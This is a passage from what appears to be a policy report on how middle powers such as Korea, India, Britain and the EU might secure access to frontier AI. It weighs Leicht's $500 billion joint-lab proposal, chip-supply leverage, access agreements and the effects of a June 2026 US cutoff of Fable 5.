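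At the first review, in January 2026, the ministry dropped Naver and NC. The judges decided that Naver's model was not independent enough because it used an image-processing component from Alibaba's Qwen. The decision kept to the aim of a fully Korean model but removed one of the country's most experienced AI companies. That month, LG's model, K-EXAONE, scored 32 on the Artificial Analysis index, which is one of many possible measures. The best American models scored about 50, so LG was far short of 95% of their score.

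India has concentrated on languages that foreign developers serve badly. Sarvam, the start-up with the large state award of chips, released a model with 105 billion weights in early 2026. It scored about a third as high as the leading models on the same index. BharatGen, a publicly funded group of universities led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, has built a smaller model for 22 Indian languages. A farmer who wants spoken advice in Marathi may get more from these models than from a more capable one that understands Marathi poorly. But the Indian models would be little help to an Indian agency defending against attackers who have a frontier model.

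### What can Britain's £500 million buy?

Britain has no developer like Mistral to support, so its Sovereign AI Unit, which has up to £500 million, invests in younger companies. In April 2026 it announced its first equity investment, in Callosum, which makes software that lets different kinds of chips work together. It also joined the funding round for Ineffable Intelligence, David Silver's London lab. It has given supercomputer time to start-ups including Cosine, and put £8 million into OpenBind, which collects data on how drug molecules attach to proteins.

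Ineffable is the only one of these that could plausibly build a frontier system. It wants to build AI that learns from its own experience instead of from human writing. This approach could make Britain a leader or produce nothing useful.

The unit's whole budget would buy roughly 13% of Ineffable at its valuation of about $5 billion, but less than 3% of either Mistral or Cohere. It would cover the staff costs of OpenAI's 110-person London office for a little under two years.

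A 3% shareholder has little say over where a company bases its managers or whom it sells to. A government investment unit can get more influence for its money by investing early, when founders still need funding and are more likely to grant specific rights, such as a veto over moving the headquarters or a guarantee that the government can keep using the company's models.

### Leicht's $500 billion proposal

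National champions have a tiny fraction of the money available to American labs. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), an essay written just after the American order against Anthropic in June, estimates that a group of democracies would need about $500 billion over four years to compete properly.

| Item | Cost | What Leicht assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion | About 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips, using 5 to 6 gigawatts |
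| Political support | $80 billion | Energy subsidies and payments to people and regions that lose out |
| Staff | $65 billion | Just over 3,000 people, most of the technical staff from leading labs |
| Temporary computing power | $25 billion | Rented chips, plus existing public supercomputers |
| Existing AI companies | $25 billion | The useful parts of roughly half the sector |
| Electricity and grids | $13 billion | $3 billion for power, the rest for new generation and grid upgrades |
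| Foreign AI agents | $3 billion | Access to American coding agents for the first 18 months |

These items total $486 billion to $511 billion. Leicht presents them as informed guesses and says the chip and data-centre figures could be far off.

Leicht budgets $10 billion over four years for 150 senior researchers at $5 million to $8 million a year each, but at those rates they would cost at most $4.8 billion. His estimate for the other 3,000 staff comes to about $3.3 million a year each, close to what OpenAI spends on its average London employee. The electricity budget looks low, because running five gigawatts at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would use it up in about eight months.

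Leicht's budget for buying companies is already out of date. Mistral and Cohere together would cost about $50 billion at their autumn valuations, twice what Leicht set aside for half the sector. None of these corrections changes the scale of the proposal, because chips and data centres make up more than half of its cost.

Leicht starts from what one major American lab is scheduled to build. His project would need less computing power than the lab to serve customers, but perhaps more for research. Three million chips is 125 times as many as JUPITER, Europe's best public supercomputer, has. At the efficiency assumed in the estimate for Large 4, these chips could perform about 2.3 × 10^28 operations in 90 days, nearly six times the estimate for a leading training run in late 2026.

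If the largest training runs keep growing four- or fivefold a year, they will pass this level in little more than a year, while the project would still be installing its chips. Growth may well slow as labs run into limits on money and electricity, and Leicht's plan seems to depend on that. He told Reed (2026) in an interview that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost, which would put the price at around $600 billion by December 2026.

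Leicht expects a basic model within months of the first data centres opening, and a frontier model within perhaps two years of the project's launch if all goes well. He thinks this model would stay at the frontier for only about three months unless the project kept investing, so governments would have to continue the subsidies until revenue from customers could replace them.

### Who would join, and who would decide?

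Leicht thinks the most likely founding members are the EU, Canada and Australia. He would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea, but doubts that they would risk their security ties with Washington. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access one level below that of members, but would not have full voting rights.

The founding members could afford $125 billion a year, which is about 0.5% of their combined annual output of roughly $25 trillion. Germany alone created a €500 billion infrastructure fund in 2025, though it plans to spend that money over 12 years.

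The members would create a company that worked much like an American lab. About seven founding researchers, each paid hundreds of millions of dollars, would run it. The company would take over teams from firms such as Mistral and Cohere but not their management or brands, because Leicht thinks the best researchers believe those firms have failed to reach the frontier.

Each member government would appoint a senior politician or official, whom Leicht calls a "project czar", to represent it. The czars and their expert staff would explain the project to ministers and tell the researchers where their governments would not compromise, for example on national security. They would have no part in technical decisions. The member governments would own the company and could later sell some shares, as European states did with the aircraft maker Airbus. A member that left early would lose its investment.

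This structure protects researchers from political interference. But the hardest decision would be whether to release a model that turned out to be dangerous, and Leicht doesn't explain whether one czar could stop a release or how many votes it would take.

### Europe's shared laboratory

European politicians and researchers often propose a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries run together. In 2024, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised a shared AI research body modelled on CERN. In January 2025, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a detailed plan for a laboratory to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI. It estimated that the laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years.

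The EU has funded much smaller projects. In November 2025 the Commission launched a pilot called RAISE, a "virtual institute" that connects researchers and helps them use AI in science. Its budget is €107 million, about a three-hundredth of what the think tank proposed. OpenEuroLLM, a separate group of universities, companies and computing centres, has €37.4 million to build open language models. In early 2026 the Commission also opened a contest, with supercomputer time as the main prize, for a European model with at least 400 billion weights, compared with about a trillion in Large 4.

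These programmes may produce good research and better models for smaller European languages, but none of them pays for the chips or salaries that a frontier lab needs. The gigafactories could eventually provide some of the chips, but all seven, with 100,000 chips each, would have less than a quarter of the number in Leicht's plan.

CERN is also a misleading comparison when it comes to openness. Its members share their results openly because findings such as the mass of a particle don't give anyone a weapon. A joint AI laboratory would have to keep its strongest models from criminals and rival states, and perhaps from some of its own researchers.

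### American chips and American coding agents

The project would depend on American technology while trying to end that dependence. The chips would come from Nvidia, and Leicht told Reed that it is unrealistic to expect Washington to keep exporting them to a project meant to build models that Washington can't control. The chip export rules don't forbid such sales to European companies, but officials could change the rules within days.

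Leicht replies that the members could threaten to withhold what American chipmakers need, such as ASML's machines, raw materials and memory. He hopes this would lead Nvidia to advocate for the project in Washington. Nvidia has its own reason to help, because it doesn't want to depend on a few huge American customers. But South Korean companies make most of the memory, and Leicht doubts South Korea would join. Without it, the founding members would have to rely mainly on ASML and hope the Dutch government was willing to carry out the threat.

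Access to coding agents may be an earlier problem. Engineers at leading labs now rely on AI agents to write and run much of their code, and the best agents are American. Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for building rival ones. Leicht suggests buying access from a less restrictive competitor until the project has its own agents. Large 4 might also help, since coding is its strongest area and nobody can withdraw its published weights.

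The danger from the US government would be greatest in the first year, when a ban on new chips would probably end the project. A ban in the third year would still leave the members with perhaps two million working chips and a team that knew how to use them.

### Quarrels over sites and access

International science projects have a mixed record on sharing out jobs and buildings. The partners in ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, argued for about 18 months over whether to build it in France or Japan. France won in 2005, and Japan received the right to choose the first director and a larger share of the jobs and contracts than its contribution would have earned. ITER was once due to start operating in 2016, but the current plan is for research to begin in 2034.

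A delay like that would be fatal for an AI lab. Leicht proposes spreading offices and data centres among the members to avoid some of the argument. That works for research offices and small experiments, but at least one member would probably need to host a very large site for training the main model. The other members would worry that the host could seize it in a crisis.

Access to the model could cause more disagreement than the choice of sites. If the first model found dangerous flaws in banking software, every member would want its own banks to get the findings first. Governments could agree in advance on how to divide computing time and share warnings. They could also give each member an encrypted copy of the weights, although each extra copy would be another target for spies.

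The US government could also get members to leave one at a time. Leicht gives the example of offering Britain new data centres and an exemption from export controls. A small country might stay in the project to avoid losing its investment, but that loss would matter less to a country that feared losing American military protection.

### Would the money do more elsewhere?

Even Leicht prefers a cheaper strategy. He told Reed that middle powers should first try to become indispensable to the American AI industry through advanced manufacturing, data centres and chip supplies. He also thinks no treasury would currently fund the joint project, because it has no clear customers and the US government could stop it.

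A government could instead fund attempts to build a different kind of AI that needs fewer chips. Ineffable and the Paris company AMI Labs are two such attempts. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded AMI to build AI that learns how the physical world works. Leicht considers such projects worth funding but unlikely to succeed, partly because he thinks a leading lab with far more chips and talent would probably find any new approach itself. Still, AMI raised about $1 billion in 2026. At that price, governments could fund dozens of similar labs for a tenth of what Leicht's project would cost.

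Leicht is much more critical of a compromise in which governments fund a lab that stays a few months behind the frontier. He argues that such a lab won't be good enough if Washington blocks access to the best models, and that countries can buy better American models if it doesn't. This overlooks short cutoffs like the one in June, which lasted less than three weeks. In that situation, a hospital can use a model from a lab like Mistral until the American one comes back. Leicht does accept that these labs weaken American leverage a little and can serve customers who don't need the best model.

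The case for spending the full $500 billion therefore holds only if the best models are decisive and the US government withholds them for years but still lets the project buy three million chips. It is less likely to allow that purchase if the first two conditions are met.

### Racing and safety

Another frontier developer could make AI more dangerous for everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models a race in which each team can move faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, adding teams can increase the risk of disaster, especially if taking risks helps a team more than skill does. A project that started behind, had cost $500 billion and faced impatient voters would be under great pressure to take risks.

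Leicht's recruitment plan would also spread dangerous knowledge. He wants to hire researchers from American labs partly for the techniques they would bring, and calls this a "somewhat legal" form of industrial espionage. Those techniques could then leak from the new project, whose security would at first be less tested than the American labs' security.

Supporters can reply that a public project would have less reason to rush out consumer products or keep children using a chatbot. Its owners could require outside testing before each release, whereas Britain's AI Security Institute relies on the voluntary cooperation of American companies. Members would also have more influence in any negotiation about limiting AI, because they could offer to slow down their own frontier programme.

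How convincing these replies are depends on what the governments would do once they neared the lead. Public ownership did not stop states from racing to build nuclear weapons. The members could make a safer choice more likely by agreeing, before they buy any chips, which test results would halt training, and by giving someone outside the project the power to enforce that agreement. Leicht's budget includes $80 billion for political support but no separate item for safety research or independent testing.

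## How can a country bargain for guaranteed access?

Most middle powers will keep buying frontier models from American companies, on terms that the seller or its government can change with little warning. ORF Middle East reports that in May 2026 a Singaporean minister, Tan Kiat How, told parliament that the government had no direct access to Claude Mythos and did not assume it would always get new models early. To get a firmer promise, a country needs something the United States would not want to lose, and an agreement that makes providing it conditional on access.

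### What makes a threat or an offer credible

A threat works only if the other side believes the country would carry it out, and a much stronger opponent is hard to convince. Suppose an American cutoff costs a country $10 billion a month and would last six months if the country did nothing, for a total of $60 billion. The country could retaliate by stopping exports that American companies need, which would cost its own firms another $8 billion a month. If this ends the cutoff after two months, the total is $36 billion and retaliation is worthwhile. If it takes four months, the total is $72 billion and the country would have done better to wait. Officials in Washington can make the same calculation, so they will worry mainly about losing exports they would miss quickly.

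A country that offers something in exchange for access risks the stronger partner accepting the offer and later breaking its side of the deal. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, the economist Caffarra (2026) raises this objection to the idea that Europe can trade its industrial data and expertise for a fair share of the gains from American AI. She argues that bargaining power comes from having other options, and that a manufacturer loses them once it has built one American model into its whole operation. Courts regularly enforce long-term contracts, so her claim that such contracts are almost never enforceable is too sweeping, but a country's position is strongest before its firms depend on one supplier.

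One way is to make it expensive for AI companies to withdraw access. Leicht's *Cut Off* suggests that a country offer American companies cheap or guaranteed electricity for data centres in return for a contractual right to their best models. A company that broke the contract could be left with a costly data centre and no power, so it would have a reason to lobby against any attempt by the US government to restrict access.

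But the US government can retaliate in another field. Leicht observes that the Trump administration uses its leverage "as a bundle", for instance by threatening to withhold intelligence when trade talks are stuck. If a country makes essential chip parts but relies on American troops, a dispute about chips could spread to its defense.

### What middle powers hold

The replacement times here are rough estimates, and they assume that American companies would start looking for a substitute immediately.

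| Asset | Time to replace it | Cost of withholding it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch lithography machines | Many years | Possible ruin of ASML, and American retaliation |
| Japanese chip materials | One to several years, depending on the material | Lost sales to customers who may not return |
| Korean memory chips | Two to three years for new factories | Damage to the country's largest export industry |
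| Energy and data-centre sites | Two to four years to build elsewhere | Lost investment, and any subsidies already paid |
| Large markets | No replacement needed while AI chips are scarce | Worse products for domestic users, and possible tariffs |
| Intelligence ties | Years for some sites | Loss of American intelligence |

The Dutch company ASML sells only about 40 of its most advanced lithography machines a year, at prices starting around $220 million, according to the Tony Blair Institute paper *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026). Its rivals Nikon and Canon have stopped trying to make them. A ban on new machines would hurt only gradually, because those already in factories would keep working. Refusing to maintain the installed machines would hurt sooner. Many of these are in Taiwan and South Korea, so Dutch pressure on Washington would hit companies there first. Sim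 and colleagues warn that ASML could collapse if it lost one of its few big markets.

In July 2019, during a dispute with South Korea over wartime forced labour, Japan restricted exports of three chipmaking chemicals to the country by requiring a separate licence for each shipment. Korean factories kept running while their owners found other suppliers or made the chemicals in South Korea. By 2022, South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride, which removes unwanted material from chips, had fallen by more than 80%. Japan lifted the controls in 2023, but its exporters had lost much of that business. The light-sensitive coatings for the most advanced chips are harder to replace, and Japanese companies make most of them.

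South Korea's memory chips may be the fastest-acting of these levers, because new AI chips can't ship without them and stocks would probably run out within months. The American company Micron makes the same kind of memory, but it couldn't quickly replace both SK Hynix and Samsung. Withholding the chips could also hurt South Korea, though. Semiconductors made up about a quarter of its exports in 2025, and about 28,500 American troops help defend the country. Its chipmakers also need American equipment. In 2025 Washington withdrew a standing permission to send such equipment to their factories in China, then replaced it with approvals that last a year.

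A country can offer energy and sites for data centres, but sources disagree about whether hosting them gives it any power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe losing access to frontier AI, argues that a company or country would "think twice" about cutting off a continent with half the world's compute. *Europe 2031 a response and call for open ended inquiry* objects that this would remedy dependence on America with more American infrastructure. The objection is good if the host has only the building. A right to cut the electricity gives the host some leverage, but using that right would also stop any service its own people get from the site. The owner could also try to ship the chips elsewhere, and because they lose value every year, the leverage shrinks as the site ages.

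Attracting the data centres also costs money. In *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, Frederike expects that Europe will have to offer tax breaks, looser environmental rules and guaranteed electricity, as American states already do. It would also have to build faster. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Special compute zones submission*, getting permission for a data centre in the EU often takes more than 48 months, in which time an American company could build one elsewhere.

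A large market gave governments some influence over software companies, which could serve another million customers at little extra cost. Leicht points out that AI companies can't, because every answer uses computing power they could sell to someone else. An AI company short of chips may hardly miss a foreign customer. Britain accounts for only about 3% of world demand for cloud services, according to Sim and colleagues, so it has little influence alone. Using market access as a threat is also risky. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

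Intelligence ties are valuable to both sides. Australia hosts Pine Gap, a joint satellite ground station that is hard to replace because it is in the middle of the continent. But Australia would probably suffer more than the United States if the two stopped sharing intelligence. In March 2025 Washington suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week while pressing it to negotiate with Russia. Offering useful expertise may be safer than threatening to withdraw it. Britain's AI Security Institute perhaps showed this when it regained early access to American models in October 2026.

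### How Washington steered the Dutch controls

The Dutch government decides which countries may buy ASML's machines, but American officials have repeatedly influenced its decisions. In 2018 the government gave ASML a licence to sell one of its most advanced machines to a Chinese customer. After a long American lobbying campaign, it let the licence lapse in 2019 before ASML had delivered the machine. In September 2023, following talks with the United States and Japan, the Netherlands also began requiring licences for some older models.

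In October 2023 Washington went further and claimed control over exports of still older ASML machines to certain Chinese factories, arguing that the machines contained American parts. A year later the Dutch government brought those models under its own licensing, so ASML could apply to The Hague instead of Washington. But the Dutch were now restricting the sales that the Americans had wanted them to restrict.

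The United States has leverage over ASML because the light sources for its best machines come from a subsidiary in San Diego. If the Dutch tried to pressure Washington by withholding these machines, American officials could block the parts. The Netherlands also depends on American military protection. Dutch export controls on China show that a country can have a near-perfect monopoly and still be unable to decide freely when to use it. They don't prove that the Netherlands acted against its wishes, since it had its own security reasons for limiting China's access to chip technology.

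The cooperation also did not win the Netherlands lasting privileges. The Biden administration's chip rule would have favoured the country, but the next administration dropped it. In June 2026, Dutch users lost access to Fable 5 like everyone else.

Washington may also discourage countries from pooling their leverage. Japan, South Korea and the EU have all joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure AI supply chains. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, saying that governments could not combine membership with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter was probably aimed at a rival organisation led by China, but its wording could also cover a club of middle powers. It is not known whether the department sent it.

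### What an access agreement could contain

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht proposes that governments negotiate framework agreements with American developers. The agreements would cover the government's own use of AI and set minimum terms for private customers. He matches the terms to three dangers of increasing severity.

The mildest risk is that a supplier raises its prices or stops offering its full-strength model. Competition is the remedy, so a government should make sure its software and data centres work with several suppliers. Besides signing contracts with them, it has to prepare to switch. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to find every program that might call a restricted model, including through automatic routing, and to check that their own rules and customer commitments allow the substitute. Switching is also possible in theory in the British cloud market, but fewer than 1%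 of customers switch each year.

A worse danger is that suppliers ration access because they need the chips for training or for American customers. A country can protect itself by paying for reserved capacity in data centres at home or in several other countries, since it can't stockpile AI answers as it does oil. At £2 per chip per hour, reserving 2,000 chips would cost about £35 million a year, whether or not anyone used them. Those chips could run nearly 30 copies of a model as large as Kimi K3. A supplier might still invent a technical reason for failing to deliver, so the contract should include compensation and let the buyer inspect how the supplier allocates its chips.

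The worst danger is a complete cutoff. For national security work, Leicht recommends secure domestic data centres, with contracts that let the government run models there. Storing the **weights in the buyer's country** gives the most protection, but developers fear theft, so the buyer would first have to protect the site against spies. Google already sells versions of its Gemini models that run on isolated machines in a customer's own data centre. For less sensitive work, Leicht recommends that allied countries keep a developer such as Mistral available as a shared fallback.

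A government could also ask for notice before a cutoff and continued service for critical users, such as hospitals and power companies. Thirty days' notice would give a hospital time to test a replacement. But a US developer can't honour either promise if the US government orders it to stop immediately, so the country needs these terms from both the company and the US government.

Defence trade offers a precedent. In 2024, after Congress had changed the law, the State Department stopped requiring individual licences for much of the trade in military technology with Britain and Australia. Both countries first had to show that their export controls were comparable to American ones. A similar exemption for frontier models could name the hospitals, utilities and agencies that would keep access during an export order, and require consultation before anyone removed them. A Commerce Secretary could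 not cancel it by letter, though Congress could repeal it.

### What governments have signed

None of the public agreements with OpenAI or Anthropic reviewed here comes close to guaranteeing access, because they aren't binding.

| Agreement | Legal status | Main subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Britain and Anthropic, February 2025 | Voluntary, not binding | Public services, science, AI supply chains |
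| Britain and OpenAI, July 2025 | Voluntary, not binding | Security research, infrastructure, public services |
| Australia and Anthropic, April 2026 | Not binding | Economic opportunities and safety |

The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* says the two sides may set up a programme to share technical information about models' abilities and risks. This could warn officials earlier about a dangerous model, but it does not give hospitals a right to keep using models that are safe. The UK's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* includes work on securing the supply chain for advanced AI. Neither memorandum is legally binding. The memorandum between Anthropic and the Australian Government (2026) states a shared intention to cooperate. The Australian Government says such arrangements "set expectations" and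 signal its willingness to work with the industry.

These agreements may still be useful. Anthropic says its agreement with Britain led to work on an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website. The assistant is meant to help people find jobs and training first. But each useful service also means the country would lose more if its access were cut off. ai@cam wants governments to use such partnerships to build domestic skills as well as obtain technology.

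Google's arrangements with Britain are more varied. Tech Policy Press' *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech With New OpenAI Partnership* describes a July 2025 deal with Google Cloud for free civil-service training and wider use of its services. A later partnership with Google DeepMind gave British scientists priority access to some research tools, which is the closest these partnerships come to reserved access. Priority puts the scientists ahead of other users but doesn't protect them from an American order to cut off access. In September 2025 the defence ministry also signed a £400 million contract for an isolated version of Google's cloud. Contracts of this kind can create enforceable duties, but the full terms of this one aren't public.

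Agreements between governments have been just as cautious. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Britain promotes exports of chips, data centres and models, as well as cooperation between the two countries' AI testing bodies. Leicht approved of the deal's general direction, but it had stalled by the time he wrote about it.

### What the think tanks recommend

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) offers four options. A country can **specialise** in one or two things that others need, as the Netherlands has done, and trade them for long-term access. It can **align** with the United States or China, as the UAE has done, and try to write access guarantees and the conditions for suspending them into a formal agreement. It can **share** costs and negotiate jointly with other countries. Or it can **hedge** by using several foreign suppliers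 and building its own systems only where independence matters most. Japan hedges by combining American chips and models with domestic ones.

Chatham House sees drawbacks to each path. Countries that specialise have to guess what AI developers will need in the 2030s. Those that align with a patron risk it becoming unwilling or unable to supply them. Members of a group need to trust each other enough to act together, and countries that hedge may make all their suppliers suspicious. After the June order, Chatham House's advice to Britain became more wary of alignment. Its paper *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) says a strategy based on closeness to the United States alone "looks less sensible with every passing day".

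IPPR divides the British debate into two camps. One accepts dependence and wants the best access terms. The other wants to spread Britain's reliance beyond the United States and build technology that other countries will depend on in return. IPPR thinks Britain is unlikely to control a chokepoint alone, even with ambitious reforms. It recommends managing dependence on American models while pooling strengths with other middle powers, so that the group becomes indispensable.

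Brookings concentrates on joint public purchasing. If ten governments each commit to buying AI systems for their hospitals or railways, under common rules on security and legal control, a company with those orders can borrow money to build the product, then improve it with data from its use. EU public bodies spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, so spending a small part of that this way would matter more than most grants. Brookings also suggests that the countries jointly buy and store advanced chips. It opposes using their chip industries as a weapon, because that would invite the confrontation they are trying to avoid.

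In the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) argue that a country loses more sovereignty by going without the best AI than by importing it. They advise governments to secure foreign models and compute, combine their demand to get suppliers' attention, and keep systems interchangeable. They say no country can maximise domestic control, access to the best technology and coherence between its government's policies all at once. The institute has received very large donations from the foundation of Larry Ellison, whose company Oracle sells cloud services to governments. Caffarra, who fears dependence more, campaigns for European suppliers.

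Some of these disagreements are about facts. Song and colleagues think that going without frontier AI would do severe damage, while Caffarra thinks this fear is exaggerated now that open-weight models are available. Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that a country which spends heavily on second-best models will have little to offer the Americans, whereas Caffarra thinks a country without alternatives will have to accept whatever terms it gets. Both could be right, since a modest fallback strengthens a country's bargaining position, while an expensive one uses money it could have spent on something the Americans need.

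They also disagree about whether middle powers can act together. The IPPR and Brookings plans depend on such cooperation, but Brookings concedes that EU countries still compete over sites, companies and jobs. Reed warns that even if these countries control something scarce, the United States would still have more leverage and a reason to start making it itself.

Other differences are about values, and better forecasts wouldn't settle them. Two ministers could agree that using an American model would make the economy 2% richer and that each year there was a one-in-twenty chance of losing access to it for a month. One might accept those terms, while the other might refuse to let a foreign government have the power to cut off a model that hospitals rely on.

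### Which measures would have worked in June?

Few of these measures would have kept Fable 5 running through the 18 days of the June 2026 order, but several would have kept some service going.

| Measure | Would it have kept Fable 5 available? | Other benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice promised by Anthropic | No | None, because Anthropic had no warning either |
| Notice promised by Washington | Only until the notice ran out | Time to switch |
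| American exemption for critical users | Yes, if Anthropic could identify them | No need to switch |
| Weights held by a local operator | Probably, with some legal risk | Time to negotiate |
| Reserved chips | No | Room to run an open model immediately |
| A second American supplier | No | Access to other models |
| An open-weight fallback | No | Service that Washington couldn't switch off |
| American data centres on home soil | No | American owners with a reason to lobby |
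| A threat to withhold chip supplies | Probably not within 18 days | Perhaps some deterrence beforehand |

The exemption is the most promising way to keep access to the best model, because the Commerce Department used a similar method when it restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of American organisations. The same method could have covered a hospital in Leeds, though Anthropic would have needed a reliable way to recognise the hospital's staff.

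Washington might have refused such an exemption while it believed the model was unsafe. An ally could at least have asked for reasons and a chance to respond. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

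Close ties with the United States did not exempt the UAE or Britain from the order, though the UAE had promised enormous investments there and Britain had shared intelligence with the Americans for some 80 years. Hedging across models and suppliers would have worked better, because Anthropic's older models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed available. But OpenAI's newest model was also limited that month, as Winter-Levy and co-authors note, so a customer of both companies could have lost the best model from each.

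For a service like the GOV.UK assistant, the cheapest protection would have been to run on an older Claude model and keep a tested open-weight model ready. Job seekers would have noticed little or no difference. A cyber-defence agency that needed Mythos 5 would have had no equal substitute, so a government should use its bargaining power to seek an exemption for users like this.
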